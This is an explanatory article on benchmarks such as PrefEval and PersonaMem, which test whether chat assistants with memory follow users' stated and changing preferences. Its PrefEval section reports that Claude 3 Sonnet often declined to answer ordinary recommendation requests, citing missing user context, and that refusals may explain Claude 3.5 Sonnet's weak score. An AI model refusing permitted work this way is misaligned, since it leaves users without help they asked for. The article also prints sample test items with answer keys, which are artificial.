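# Testing whether chat assistants with memory stay consistent with what users have told them

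## What does it mean for an assistant to stay consistent with a user?

A memory-augmented assistant is a chat assistant that can draw on earlier conversations with the same user, as ChatGPT and Claude can today. It uses a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to text. The model retains nothing about the user between replies, so any information it needs about them must be in its input. The assistant stays consistent with a user when its replies fit what the user has told it in earlier sessions (a session is one continuous conversation) and continue to fit as the user's life changes.

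Researchers measure consistency with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring them. A typical item supplies a history, meaning a series of sessions with one user, adds a new request, and checks the reply against something the user said earlier. In a well-known example from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the PrefEval benchmark, a user tells the assistant "I don't like jazz" and later asks for ideas for a trip to New Orleans, where many popular attractions involve jazz. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the PersonaMem benchmark, describes a user who likes pizza, discovers a gluten allergy, mentions trying gluten-free options, and some sessions later asks what to eat.

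An assistant with memory can give different users very different answers to the same question. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste identical prompts into their own accounts, and also gave the prompts to the underlying models outside any user account. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time outside user accounts and 35% of the time within them. Memory may not explain all of that gap, since chat products also add their own instructions to the model. The variety also does not show that the answers suited the users, which a tester can judge only by knowing what each user had told the assistant.

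### How information gets from one session to the next

The simplest method is to put the whole history into the model's input every time. Researchers call a test run this way a long-context condition. The model receives every detail, but the computation needed grows with every conversation, and models get worse at using a detail as the text around it gets longer. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by giving GPT-4o only the sessions that held the answer, then the same sessions within a history of about 115,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Accuracy fell from 87.0% to 60.6%. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the size of the drop is dated.

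Retrieval avoids the long input. The system turns the user's request into a search query, ranks stored passages by how closely they match it, and adds the best few to the model's input. This works well when the request resembles the passage. For example, "What music do I dislike?" resembles "I don't like jazz" in both wording and meaning. But "What should I do in New Orleans?" doesn't mention music, so the remark about jazz may rank below a dozen old messages about hotels.

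The remaining option is to have a model read the sessions and write notes, which are then included in later conversations. The notes can be short enough to include every time, so a preference can reach the model even when the request looks nothing like it. However, the model writing the notes has to select what to keep before anyone knows what the user will ask. Wu and colleagues found that reducing conversations to separate facts about the user lowered accuracy overall because information was lost, though it helped with questions that combine several sessions. A memory module is a component that stores extracts or summaries like these and supplies some of them to the model.

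Commercial products mix these methods. According to OpenAI's 2026 post *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. ChatGPT wrote to the list during conversations, usually after a strong cue such as an instruction to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and works out what to carry forward. The 2026 version builds on that process and shows users a summary they can correct.

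According to OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory does not retain everything from every conversation, and ChatGPT searches the history only when earlier context seems likely to improve the answer. So the New Orleans request can go wrong because the system never kept the remark about jazz, or because nothing in the request prompted it to search the history. The user can't tell which happened by reading the summary, since it may leave out things that memory can still draw on.

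Claude works differently, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It can search old chats by retrieval when the user prompts it to, and it saves notes by topic during a conversation. By default, it does not store sensitive information, such as details about the user's health. A gluten allergy seems to fall under that rule. If so, when an assistant suggests ordinary pizza to the allergic user, the reply alone doesn't show whether its memory failed or it was respecting a privacy setting.

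### Facts, attributes and preferences

The things a user reveals are not all of one kind. Some are plain facts: a car bought last month, a work trip to Singapore in July. Others are persona attributes, lasting facts about the user such as an occupation, an allergy, a family or a habit. Then there are stated preferences, the likes, dislikes and requirements that the user has put into words. (An implicit preference is one that must be inferred from the user's choices, tasks or passing remarks.)

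Each kind of information constrains a reply differently. A fact, such as the month of the trip, is usually something the assistant has to get right. A persona attribute usually limits which answers are suitable, rather than being the answer itself. The gluten allergy, for example, rules out dishes in every conversation about food, even if nobody mentions it. A stated preference is less binding, because the user who dislikes jazz may stop disliking it, or set the dislike aside for one evening because a friend is visiting.

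Researchers and companies define these categories differently. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) puts personal attributes and constraints under user information, and habits and requirements under preferences. OpenAI groups personal preferences and constraints together, with "I'm vegetarian" as the example, and counts "I live near San Francisco" as an implicit preference because local suggestions would suit that user better. Two scores for "preferences" may therefore cover rather different material. The pizza case also spans two categories, since the liking is a preference and the allergy is an attribute. When they conflict, the allergy has to take priority.

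### Noticing, keeping, updating and acting

An assistant can fail a user at several points, first by not noticing the information. People often reveal things while asking for something else. In LongMemEval, for example, a simulated user might mention buying a new car while asking for help with car insurance. In August 2024 Wu and colleagues tested two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, on 97 questions with short histories of three to six sessions. Coze often failed to record what users had said indirectly.

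ChatGPT's typical fault in that trial was overwriting crucial details as the chat went on. Running on GPT-4o, it answered 58% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when given the full chat history. Because the model was the same, the memory probably caused most of the drop. Both products have changed a great deal since.

A superseded preference is one that the user has since changed or withdrawn. Overwriting it with the new one can lose information the assistant still needs. The pizza lover, for example, never took back the liking for pizza. If the system deletes that preference, it has no reason to suggest gluten-free pizza, which may well be the best option. If the system keeps the preference unqualified, it will suggest ordinary pizza. In one sample reply that Jiang and colleagues wrote for a similar user, the assistant asks how the allergy has been and supposes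 that the restaurant had a gluten-free pizza. To reply like that, an assistant needs both preferences and the reason for the change.

Information can also go out of date without anyone contradicting it. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for dinner tips in Singapore, then flies home. When the user later asks for something open tonight, the assistant suggests takeaways in Singapore. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), which introduces the Memora benchmark, treats handling such changes as a separate requirement of long-term memory and criticises earlier benchmarks for testing mostly shallow retrieval across sessions.

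The last step is acting on the information, which an assistant can fail to do even when it can recall it. A tester could probe the user's dislike of jazz by asking "Which kind of music did I say I don't like?", which names the topic and asks for a lookup. A request to plan a weekend in New Orleans "keeping in mind what I've told you" leaves out the topic but still indicates that something the user said earlier is relevant. If the request is only for a weekend plan, without either hint, the assistant has to connect the city with music and music with an old remark, then change the itinerary accordingly. A system could answer the lookup question correctly every time and still send the user to a jazz club. Outside a test, people mostly make requests without these hints, and a user who has to add a reminder each time gains little from having told the assistant once.

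OpenAI's internal evaluations score factual recall and adherence to preferences separately. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports 2026 scores of 82.8% for recall and 71.3% for adherence, up from 67.9% and 55.3% a year earlier. Recall scored higher in both years, although the two tests use different prompts, which may explain some of the gap. Wu and colleagues give clearer evidence that finding information and using it are separate steps. Even when a system had retrieved everything it needed, its accuracy rose by as much as 10 points when the passages were laid out in a structured format and the model took notes before answering.

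### One item, scored two ways

Wu and colleagues represent a test item with four parts: the dated sessions *S*, a question *q*, the date *t* when the user asks it, and an answer *a*, which can be a short phrase or a description of what a good reply would contain. Most later benchmarks use roughly this format but differ in how they evaluate the reply.

Suppose that *S* includes the remark about jazz, followed by several unrelated sessions, and that *q* is "I have a free weekend in New Orleans. What should I do?" In multiple-choice scoring the model picks one of several prepared replies:

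- (a) an evening at Preservation Hall, then the clubs on Frenchmen Street
- (b) the streetcar through the Garden District, then the National WWII Museum
- (c) a jazz brunch in the French Quarter and a riverboat cruise with a live band
- (d) the New Orleans Jazz Museum and a walk through Louis Armstrong Park

The correct answer is (b). The wrong options, called distractors, all conflict with a preference the user stated. In other benchmarks, distractors use outdated or irrelevant information about the user. A program compares the model's letter with the answer key, so scoring is instant and requires no judgement.

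The chance level, the score expected from random guessing, is 25% on items like this one, so middling scores are less impressive than they look. If a system knows the answer to a share *s* of the items and guesses the rest, its expected score is *s* + (1 − *s*)/4. A system that knows a third of the answers would therefore score 50% on average. Anyone reading the four options can also tell that the item is about jazz, which they could not tell from the request alone.

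In open-ended scoring, the model writes its own reply, and a person or another model, called an LLM judge, grades it. The LLM judge receives the stated preference, the request, the reply and a set of instructions, and returns a verdict. Open-ended scoring is closer to what an assistant really does, and it allows replies that an answer key would not include. The model might propose the Garden District, the museum and dinner at a restaurant that happens to have a jazz trio. Whether that breaks the preference depends on how strict the instructions are. The model might instead ask what the user enjoys and suggest nothing. That reply respects the dislike of jazz, so a judge that checks only for violations would pass it, even though it doesn't help a user who wanted a plan.

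How much we can trust the judge depends on what it grades. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and found that it agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. But many of the answers in their test are short phrases, which are easier to check than an itinerary.

Written replies have no fixed chance level. The nearest equivalent is the score of an assistant with no memory, which depends on the request. If a user dislikes jazz, a generic answer about New Orleans will probably include it and fail, while a generic answer about Reykjavik would probably pass even though the assistant remembered nothing. Zhao and colleagues therefore chose requests where an answer that ignores the user's preference is likely to go against it.

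### History

Persona-based testing began with the chatbot's own character. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) paid pairs of people to chat while playing characters described in a few lines ("I am a vegetarian. I like swimming."), then trained models on the conversations so that a chatbot would keep a steady personality. "Persona" there meant the speaker's own profile, not the user's attributes as in today's memory benchmarks. The team already scored models both on text they generated and on picking the real next line out of 20 candidates, where chance is 5%. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) tested personalization to the user, with seven tasks built from people's past papers, reviews, emails and posts, such as predicting how many stars a reviewer would give a product, but none involved a conversation with an assistant. *Evaluating Very Long-Term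 Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced the LoCoMo dataset, which uses direct questions to test recall of conversations between two simulated speakers. These conversations average 300 turns and span up to 35 sessions. LongMemEval followed later that year with histories between a user and an assistant, and included questions about information that had changed or that the user had never given.

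According to *Beyond Recall* (2026), LoCoMo and LongMemEval are still in use, and memory systems now report scores between 68% and 85% on LongMemEval. The paper also notes that every LongMemEval target is stated literally in the conversation, and that a system ranked at the top on LongMemEval can rank near the bottom on the paper's own test, which concerns how a particular person reasons. *PERMA* (2026) objects that such benchmarks test access to a long history but not how an assistant pieces together a user's preferences as conversations go on. The mix of questions in LongMemEval supports this objection. Of the 500 questions in its standard set, *ContextFact* (2026) counts 133 that depend on dates and times, 78 on updated information, and 30 on preferences.

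## How does PrefEval test whether a stated preference is followed?

PrefEval tests the New Orleans problem with 1,000 different preferences. Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In each item, a user reveals a preference, unrelated conversation follows, and the user then makes a request that bears on the preference without mentioning it. The whole conversation stays in the model's input, which makes this a long-context condition. No memory module has to save or retrieve the remark, so a memory module can't be the reason a model suggests a jazz club.

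### How the team built the items

Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote about 10,000 pairs of a preference and a query on 20 everyday topics, such as hotels, diet, fashion, pets and learning styles. Human labellers and other models then removed pairs whose query contradicted the preference, already took it into account, or couldn't be answered without more information, such as a city. About 3,000 pairs remained, and Zhao and colleagues picked roughly 50 per topic by hand.

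PrefEval pairs each preference with a query likely to draw an answer that breaks it, so that a reply would seldom pass by luck. For example, a user who avoids floral patterns asks for spring dresses, a user with a phobia of birds asks for an interactive pet to keep in an apartment, and a user who finds historic hotels old-fashioned asks where to stay in Rome. To find such queries, PrefEval had five models answer without seeing the preference, and favoured the pairs where those answers broke it most often.

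This seems to have worked. In *Leto*, Chen and Paracha (2026) ran the queries on a model with no access to the earlier conversation, and only 1.4% of its replies passed. But the difficulty varies by topic. In the 2025 experiments, Mistral 8x7B passed 42% of the pet items after 10 turns of unrelated chat but under 4% of the diet items, perhaps because ordinary advice about pets is less likely to violate the user's preference.

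Selecting questions that are likely to lead a model to violate the stated preference also lowers every score. A 10% score on PrefEval doesn't mean that a model ignores 90% of what people tell it in normal use, where most requests don't conflict with anything the user has said.

Each preference comes in three forms, which makes 3,000 items. In the explicit form, the user states the preference in one sentence. In the choice-based form, the user asks for something related, the assistant offers four options, and the user picks the only one that fits the preference. For example, one user picks the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* over three games with pixel art. This is decent evidence that the user dislikes pixel art, but not proof, since all three rejected games are also indie titles. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a choice can't guarantee that the inferred preference is correct.

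In the persona-driven form, the user spends four to eight turns on another subject and mentions the preference in passing. For example, a school librarian planning a reading event says they like places with a café where they can get a gluten-free snack, because they have a severe intolerance. The user still states the information, so the model mainly has to notice it rather than infer it. The intolerance is a persona attribute rather than a matter of taste, but PrefEval gives mistakes about allergies, phobias and tastes the same weight, whether they concern peanuts or pixel art.

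PrefEval draws the unrelated turns at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million real conversations between people and 25 language models. Ten turns are about 3,000 tokens, and 300 turns are about 100,000. These turns are other people's chats on other subjects. A real user's history would contain many other remarks about travel or food, which would make the preference harder to pick out.

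### From four checks to a verdict

Claude 3 Sonnet also acts as the judge of the written replies. It answers four yes/no questions about each one, in separate prompts:

- Does the reply violate the user's preference?
- Does it acknowledge a preference? Any preference counts here, right or wrong, but the judge has to quote the sentence.
- Does the preference in that sentence differ from the real one? If so, the model has hallucinated it.
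- Is the reply helpful, meaning that it makes real suggestions and doesn't apologise for failing to remember?

A fixed table of rules then turns the answers into one of four error types. A reply that matches none of them counts as correct. Here is how some replies to the New Orleans request would come out:

| Reply | Violates? | Acknowledges? | Hallucinates? | Helpful? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
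| "Start at Preservation Hall, then try the clubs on Frenchmen Street." | Yes | No | n/a | Yes | Preference-unaware violation |
| "Since you love live jazz, book Preservation Hall for Friday." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Preference hallucination violation |
| "You don't like jazz, so see the Garden District on Saturday, then have a jazz brunch on Sunday." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Inconsistency violation |
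| "I'm sorry, I have no record of your tastes. What do you enjoy?" | No | No | n/a | No | Unhelpful response |
| "As jazz isn't your thing, take the streetcar through the Garden District and visit the WWII Museum." | No | Yes | No | Yes | Correct |

The helpfulness check fails replies that avoid jazz only because they suggest nothing. The judge's instructions also require a "no" if a reply says the assistant can't recall the user's tastes, even if it then suggests a sensible weekend without jazz.

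The other rules are lenient. A reply that suggests the streetcar and the museum without mentioning jazz counts as correct, even if the model satisfied the preference by chance. "Since you love military history, visit the WWII Museum" also counts as correct, although the user never mentioned loving military history, because an invented preference is an error only when the reply also violates the real one.

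The violation prompt tells the judge to answer "yes" when a recommendation contradicts the preference without giving a reason or acknowledging the preference. The jazz brunch reply does acknowledge it, so a judge that took the wording literally might not call the reply a violation, and inconsistency errors would then hardly ever be recorded. Claude 3 Sonnet did report such errors, so it evidently didn't take the wording literally. When Zhao and colleagues checked 200 verdicts by hand, they disagreed with about 5%. Researchers still use these prompts, and *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the violation check.

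### The first results

PrefEval's main finding, reported in 2025, was that most models followed users' preferences less than 10% of the time after only 10 unrelated turns. That holds for the two implicit forms of preference and for restaurant recommendations, where eight of the ten models scored under 10%. Models did slightly better with explicit preferences across all 20 topics, where the averages for six models ranged from 9.7% to 17.4%. After 300 unrelated turns, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku both averaged about 8%. Every model in the study is from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are out of date.

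The strongest models of the time took only the restaurant items, with and without a one-sentence reminder. Amazon Science's *PrefEval Benchmark*, the project's code repository, ranks ten models on this subset. Five of them scored as follows:

| Model | No help, 10 turns | No help, 300 turns | Reminder, 10 turns | Reminder, 300 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50% | 14% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 5% | 98% | 23% |
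| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5% | 4% | 96% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 9% | 91% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 2% | 45% | 2% |

The detailed percentages are multiples of 1/56, which implies that the topic has only 56 items. A score of 7% is therefore four correct replies, and the gap between 5% and 7% is a single item. No other model scored above 11% without help, and o1-preview's lead is far too large to be noise. It was OpenAI's first reasoning model, a type that works through intermediate steps before answering. Zhao and colleagues caution that the comparison may be unfair because o1-preview may use more computation per reply.

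### What a one-sentence reminder changes

The reminder is an instruction, placed straight after the query, to take the earlier discussion into account and answer consistently with the user's preference. It doesn't include the preference or its location in the conversation, so a model that then avoids jazz must have found the remark and inferred what it ruled out.

GPT-4o went from 7% to 98% with this sentence. So after 10 turns it could still find and apply the preference in nearly every item, but mostly did not until the user asked. Average scores over all 20 topics rose similarly, from 13% to 99% for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 17% to 90% for the much smaller Mistral 7B.

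At 300 turns, the reminder still raised o1-preview from 14% to 98%, so the model could again follow the preference, even across 100,000 tokens, but usually didn't without a reminder. With the reminder, GPT-4o reached only 23% and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 5%. The length of the conversation was a real obstacle for these two models, and consulting the user's preferences more often would not have been enough.

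The reminder tells the model that a relevant preference exists, so it doesn't test recall alone. With prompts of this kind, models invented preferences more often, and Claude 3 Sonnet frequently declined to answer, citing a lack of context about the user. Refusals might also explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 45% with the reminder after 10 turns while its predecessor scored 96%. It seems unlikely that the newer model was so much worse at finding one sentence in 3,000 tokens.

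PrefEval has no direct recall questions, such as "What did I say I don't like?", so whether a model failed to recall a preference or failed to use it must be inferred from the effect of the reminder. Later benchmarks measure recall directly. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) pairs a lookup question, such as "What multi-course dining style do I enjoy?", with a separate test of whether the preference affects a reply. *BenchPreS* (2026) includes a recall check in which all ten models recovered every target preference, so failed recall does not explain their mistakes in applying those preferences.

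### Other prompts, retrieval and fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues tried three more ways to help. In self-critique, the model drafts a reply, checks it against the user's preferences and rewrites it. Another method shows the model five worked examples in which an assistant reasons from a preference to a recommendation. The retrieval method finds the five earlier exchanges most similar to the query and puts them in front of the model again. These are the averages for Claude 3 Sonnet on explicit preferences:

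| Method | 10 turns | 70 turns | 300 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| Reminder | 99% | 87% | 55% |
| Self-critique | 93% | 63% | 22% |
| Worked examples | 79% | 34% | 26% |
| Retrieval | 92% | 78% | 70% |

The plain reminder beat the more elaborate prompts at every length, and retrieval held up best in the longest conversations. But all four methods tell the model that the user's preferences matter, and even the retrieval prompt ends by asking it to follow any relevant preference it finds. Only the first row measures whether the model follows preferences without being told they matter, and the last row doesn't separate the effect of retrieval from the effect of the instruction. When Chen and Paracha gave a model raw passages retrieved by similarity, accuracy was just 13.1% after ten turns. They used a different model and setup, but a missing instruction would account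 for a good part of the difference.

How well retrieval worked also depended heavily on the topic. Claude 3 Sonnet stayed at 88% for hotels at all three lengths, but fell from 63% to 37% and then 26% for diet. A likely reason is that a remark about an allergy, like the one about jazz, may not share vocabulary with the request it affects. Fetching ten exchanges instead of five found the preference more often but didn't improve the replies.

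In a 100-turn conversation, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku followed a preference much less often when the user stated it around turn 50 than near the start or end. The main experiments put the preference at the very start, one of the positions where these two models did better.

Any kind of help changes the mix of errors. Without help, most failures are preference-unaware violations, like the plain recommendation of Preservation Hall. Prompting removes many of these, but the assistant then sometimes states the right preference and violates it anyway, or bases its reply on a preference the user never had. Invented preferences and unhelpful replies become more common as the conversation gets longer.

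Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples, gave strong results without any prompt at test time. The team collected Mistral 7B's own replies to queries that included a reminder, trained the model on them for 80% of the topics, and tested it on the rest, where it outperformed retrieval. Training on conversations with 10 unrelated turns between the preference and the query also improved results in conversations with 70. Although the training data contained only explicit preferences, the score on hotel items rose from 15% to 74% in the persona-driven form and from 11% to 52% in the choice-based form.

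The model was trained on its own replies, so it learned few new facts or skills from them. It mainly learned to do without a reminder what it could already do with one. This supports the interpretation that the reminder experiment showed a failure to use preferences unprompted, rather than an inability to use them. However, every training item contains a preference that the reply should use, so a model trained this way could also learn to bring up preferences when they aren't wanted. PrefEval has no items that would detect this.

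### Why extra preferences helped

Zhao and colleagues scattered preferences on other topics through the conversation and then asked about the one the user had stated first. With the reminder, Claude 3 Sonnet followed that first preference more often as the number of others grew, and two Mistral models showed the same trend.

Models also followed a preference more often when the conversation included a conflicting one than when the preference stood alone. For five topics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a preference that conflicted with the original. The team placed the conflicting preference earlier in a 100-turn conversation and the original later, then tested whether models followed the original. Three of the four models also did better with a conflicting preference than with an unrelated one, while Mistral 8x7B did about equally well with both.

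The team's explanation is that a second statement about a subject reinforces its importance, even if it contradicts the first. A user who asks for detailed summaries of papers and later for concise ones has shown twice that length matters. This fits the reminder result, in that any mention of preferences seems to act as a weak reminder that the user has some.

The conflict experiment does not show that models handle changes of mind well, because the tested preference was always the later of the two. A model that gave more weight to the more recent statement would do well without recognising that anything had changed. On the PrefEval website, the team makes the milder claim that conflicting preferences do not affect models.

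### PrefEval in 2026

The newest model on the official leaderboard is o1-preview, from September 2024, and nobody appears to have published PrefEval scores for the frontier models of 2026. o1-preview did well early on, which suggests that current reasoning models would score far above 10%, but how often they would follow a stated preference without being reminded is unknown.

Researchers now use the benchmark mostly to compare memory systems, often with older models answering. In November 2026 Chen and Paracha reported that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, passed 3.3% of items after ten unrelated turns when it had the full history. Six existing memory systems scored between 9.4% and 44.2%, and their own system, Leto, scored 60.5%. Leto writes a short profile of the user's standing preferences and includes it in every conversation, so the model doesn't have to find the preference among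 pages of unrelated chat. When the text Leto supplied contained the preference (judging by overlapping words), the model still followed it only 64% of the time. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because Chen and Paracha describe a correct reply as one that neither breaks the preference nor invents one, which is stricter than the 2025 rules.

Other recent work changes the test itself. *MemFold* (2026) uses only the 1,000 persona-driven items, with Gemini as the judge. *PGMem* (2026) joins many pairs into one growing conversation, so the competing text consists of other preferences instead of random chats. *N* pairs yield *N*(*N* + 1)/2 questions, or 55 for ten pairs. PrefEval also has a four-option version of every item, and *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) reports only that version, with 50 turns between the preference and the question. A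 PrefEval accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the form of the preference, the amount of unrelated text and the scoring method.

All these variants mainly test whether something the user said once changes a later recommendation. Zhao and colleagues left fact-checking out of scope, so a reply can pass even if it sends the user with a peanut allergy to a Thai restaurant that it wrongly describes as peanut-free. *PairPref* (2026) also classes PrefEval as a test of following preferences but not of suppressing them where they don't apply.

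PrefEval's other large gap is preference updates. Outside the conflict experiment, each item has one preference, which the user never revises. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) therefore treats PrefEval as a test of preference recall and uses PersonaMem for users whose profiles change. PrefEval's encouraging result with conflicting preferences may not carry over to such users. In *HorizonBench* (2026), life events change users' preferences, and models failed to infer the change even when their input contained only the relevant conversations, a median of 5,300 tokens.

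## How does PersonaMem test whether an assistant keeps up with a changing user?

PersonaMem's simulated users change their minds and explain why, which PrefEval's almost never do. Jiang and colleagues, most of them at the University of Pennsylvania, released the first version in April 2025. Each item gives a model the user's history up to some date, a new message from the user and four possible replies. Only one reply fits the user as they are on that date, so the same message can have different right answers at different points in a history.

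### From a few sentences to a million tokens

Each user begins as a sketch of one to three sentences from PersonaHub, a large collection of machine-written personas. GPT-4o expands the sketch in stages, first adding demographic details and a dated timeline of general events over about ten years, such as studies and career moves. Its instructions are to include good and bad events, some trivial (what the person ate that day) and some with lasting effects.

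GPT-4o then writes a separate history for each of 15 conversation topics, including food, travel, therapy and legal advice. It lists 20 activities related to the topic and randomly assigns ten to the user's likes and ten to their dislikes. The prompt asks for activities that people commonly enjoy, so that a dislike can plausibly turn into a like. GPT-4o then adds dated events, some of which reverse a preference and give the reason. For example, a user might swear off cooking classes after a stressful evening and later enjoy one that a neighbour runs. The histories also serve as the answer key because they show what the user likes on any given date.

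Next, GPT-4o turns each stretch of the timeline into a session of 15 to 30 turns. Before each turn that draws on an event, it writes a side note citing the event. The team later removes these notes. GPT-4o also rereads the session for events it has left out, because a missing event would break the chain of updates. The team prompts it to have the user mention a change and the reason for it without explicitly bringing up the old event. A model taking the test must therefore connect the new statement with one from an earlier session.

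Finally, the team joins the sessions in time order. Ten sessions make a history of about 32,000 tokens, 20 make about 128,000, and 60 make about a million. Only sessions on the same topic have to keep their order, so the team can arrange one set of sessions into several histories. It also adds a few short exchanges about general knowledge or programming between sessions. Most of the text still concerns the same user, whereas PrefEval's filler comes from strangers' chats.

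The benchmark has over 180 histories and about 6,000 items, but only 20 personas. Three volunteers checked the quality of 90 items, all from one persona. They judged the keyed reply correct in 97.8% of items and better than every alternative in 90%, though they agreed only moderately with one another on the second judgment. If that 90% rate holds across the benchmark, even a perfect assistant could score several points below 100%.

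### Seven kinds of request

The new message belongs to one of seven types. The last column gives the average score of 15 models on the 128,000-token histories, where guessing would get 25%.

| Type | Example | Mainly tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall shared facts | A user whose friends loved a shared playlist later asks for creative ways to share music. The right reply mentions playlists. | Facts | 46% |
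| Acknowledge the latest preference | A user who has moved from Italian to Mediterranean food mentions an Italian meal. The reply notes the newer preference. | Updating | 43% |
| Track the full evolution | A user is thinking about a cooking class. The reply recalls that they once disliked the idea and later warmed to it. | Updating | 62% |
| Revisit the reasons | A user with a gluten allergy mentions an Italian restaurant. The reply asks about the allergy. | Updating | 72% |
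| Suggest new ideas | A user asks for a restaurant they haven't ordered from before. | Application | 18% |
| Recommend in line with preferences | A user who now prefers Mediterranean seafood asks about lifestyle changes. The reply suggests a Mediterranean diet. | Application | 43% |
| Generalize to new scenarios | A user who likes yoga for its fixed weekly schedule has no time to cook. The reply suggests weekly bento deliveries. | Application | 36% |

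The labels in the third column are approximate. The reason for a change does not itself change, so the fifth cooking or restaurant question about it has the same answer as the first. Some application items also require a debatable inference, since a person can like routine in exercise but hate it at dinner.

### The 2025 results

The best models, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, each scored 52% overall. OpenAI's o1 scored 50%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 26%, did no better than guessing. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Reasoning models had no advantage, although o1-preview had a large lead on PrefEval. Four models were also tested on the million-token version, where Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 52% to 45% and Llama 4 Maverick from 43% to 28%.

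Jiang and colleagues conclude that models recall simple facts reasonably well. The table supports this for the reasons behind a change, but less so for other facts. Models averaged 72% on the reasons and 46% on other facts, which, after allowing for guessing, correspond to knowing about 63% and 28% of the answers. They scored below chance at suggesting new ideas, probably more because of the prepared replies than because of memory.

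Scores also depended on how many sessions ago the user had last mentioned the relevant preference. In the 128,000-token histories, models averaged 74% at one session, 46% at two and about 35% at ten to twelve, but 60% at 17. Jiang and colleagues compare this pattern to the known tendency of models to overlook information in the middle of a long input.

The data only partly fit that explanation. At 20 sessions back, near the start of the history, the average fell to 37% again, about as low as in the middle. All 15 models improved between 16 and 17 sessions back, including those that did badly everywhere else, so the items at 17 sessions may have been easier. The million-token histories show a shallower dip, from 47% for the most recent sessions to around 30% in parts of the middle, then 38% for the earliest. A cleaner test would keep the question fixed and move the same preference to different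 positions, as PrefEval did with its 100-turn conversations.

### Why recounting a change is easier than acting on it

Models could often explain why a user had changed their mind but were much worse at choosing a reply that took the new preference into account. Jiang and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that asking about the whole sequence of changes makes the task easier by encouraging the model to reason through them. If this were the main reason, reasoning models should have done better than others on questions that test acknowledging the latest preference, because they work through intermediate steps anyway. But o1 scored 54% on those questions, about the same as the best non-reasoning models, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 42%.

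Another explanation is that a history contains conflicting statements about a user's preferences but not about the reasons for them. If it includes both "I love Italian food" and "I prefer Mediterranean now", a model that finds only the first will pick the wrong reply. The same history will contain only one account of the reason, a gluten allergy.

The prepared replies may also make recounting easier. A correct reply about the cooking class describes events in the history, so the model can check it against the text. The bento delivery appears nowhere in the history, so to choose it, a model has to work out what the user liked about yoga and apply that to food.

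The type called "acknowledge the latest preference" may also test something closer to applying a preference than acknowledging it. Jiang and colleagues print a prompt for generating these items that asks for a recommendation fitting the user's most recent preference. They print the same prompt for suggesting new ideas, so one of the two may be a mistake. If the prompt is correct for the "acknowledge" type, it would help explain why acknowledging a preference and making a recommendation have the same average, 43%.

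### Later scores on the same test

Researchers now use the first PersonaMem mostly to compare memory systems. In *RGMem* (2025), GPT-4.1 reached 74.0% with the paper's memory system. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) reports 69.2% for its system, the highest score of the ten systems compared. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, for most of its comparisons. Given the full history, the model scored 42.2% at 32,000 tokens and 20.7% at 128,000. The paper's system raised these scores to 73.5% and 62.0%, after training on 423 PersonaMem items.

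These results show that systems can score above 52%, but scores from different papers can't be ranked against each other. A-Mem, a system that stores linked notes, scored 64.0% in the first paper and 65.3% in the second, but in the third it scored 55.4% on the shorter histories and 39.9% on the longer ones. The tests also differ in content. *All-in-One Memory* breaks its scores down into five of the seven question types, leaving out the latest preference and new ideas, two of the harder ones. This may partly explain why it lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 40% when Jiang and colleagues measured 26%.

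Sample size is also a problem. *MemFold* uses 50 questions for the shorter histories and 233 for the longer ones. With 50 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, which is enough to hide most of the differences between systems.

The uneven pattern across question types has persisted, at least in part. The system in *All-in-One Memory* scores 82.8% on questions about the reasons behind a change and 54.6% on recommendations. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) evaluates newer models on a different test, a successor that includes a task on tracking preference changes. The best configuration reached 53.7% overall.

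### Changes the user never announces

PersonaMem's users tell the assistant when their preferences change. In real life, people often mention a new job or a baby but not the changes in preference that follow. *HorizonBench*, from researchers at Meta and several universities, tests this case. In its opening example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, but doesn't tell the assistant that her preference has changed. Later she wonders aloud whether a boss should aim for respect or popularity. An assistant that responds with probing questions has remembered her old preference but missed the change.

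To create such cases, a program keeps a graph of each simulated user's preferences and links related ones, such as diet, restaurant choices and social outings. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, and a change affects two to five linked preferences at once. A short conversation mentions the event but not the new preferences, which later conversations may express. The histories span six months and average 163,000 tokens.

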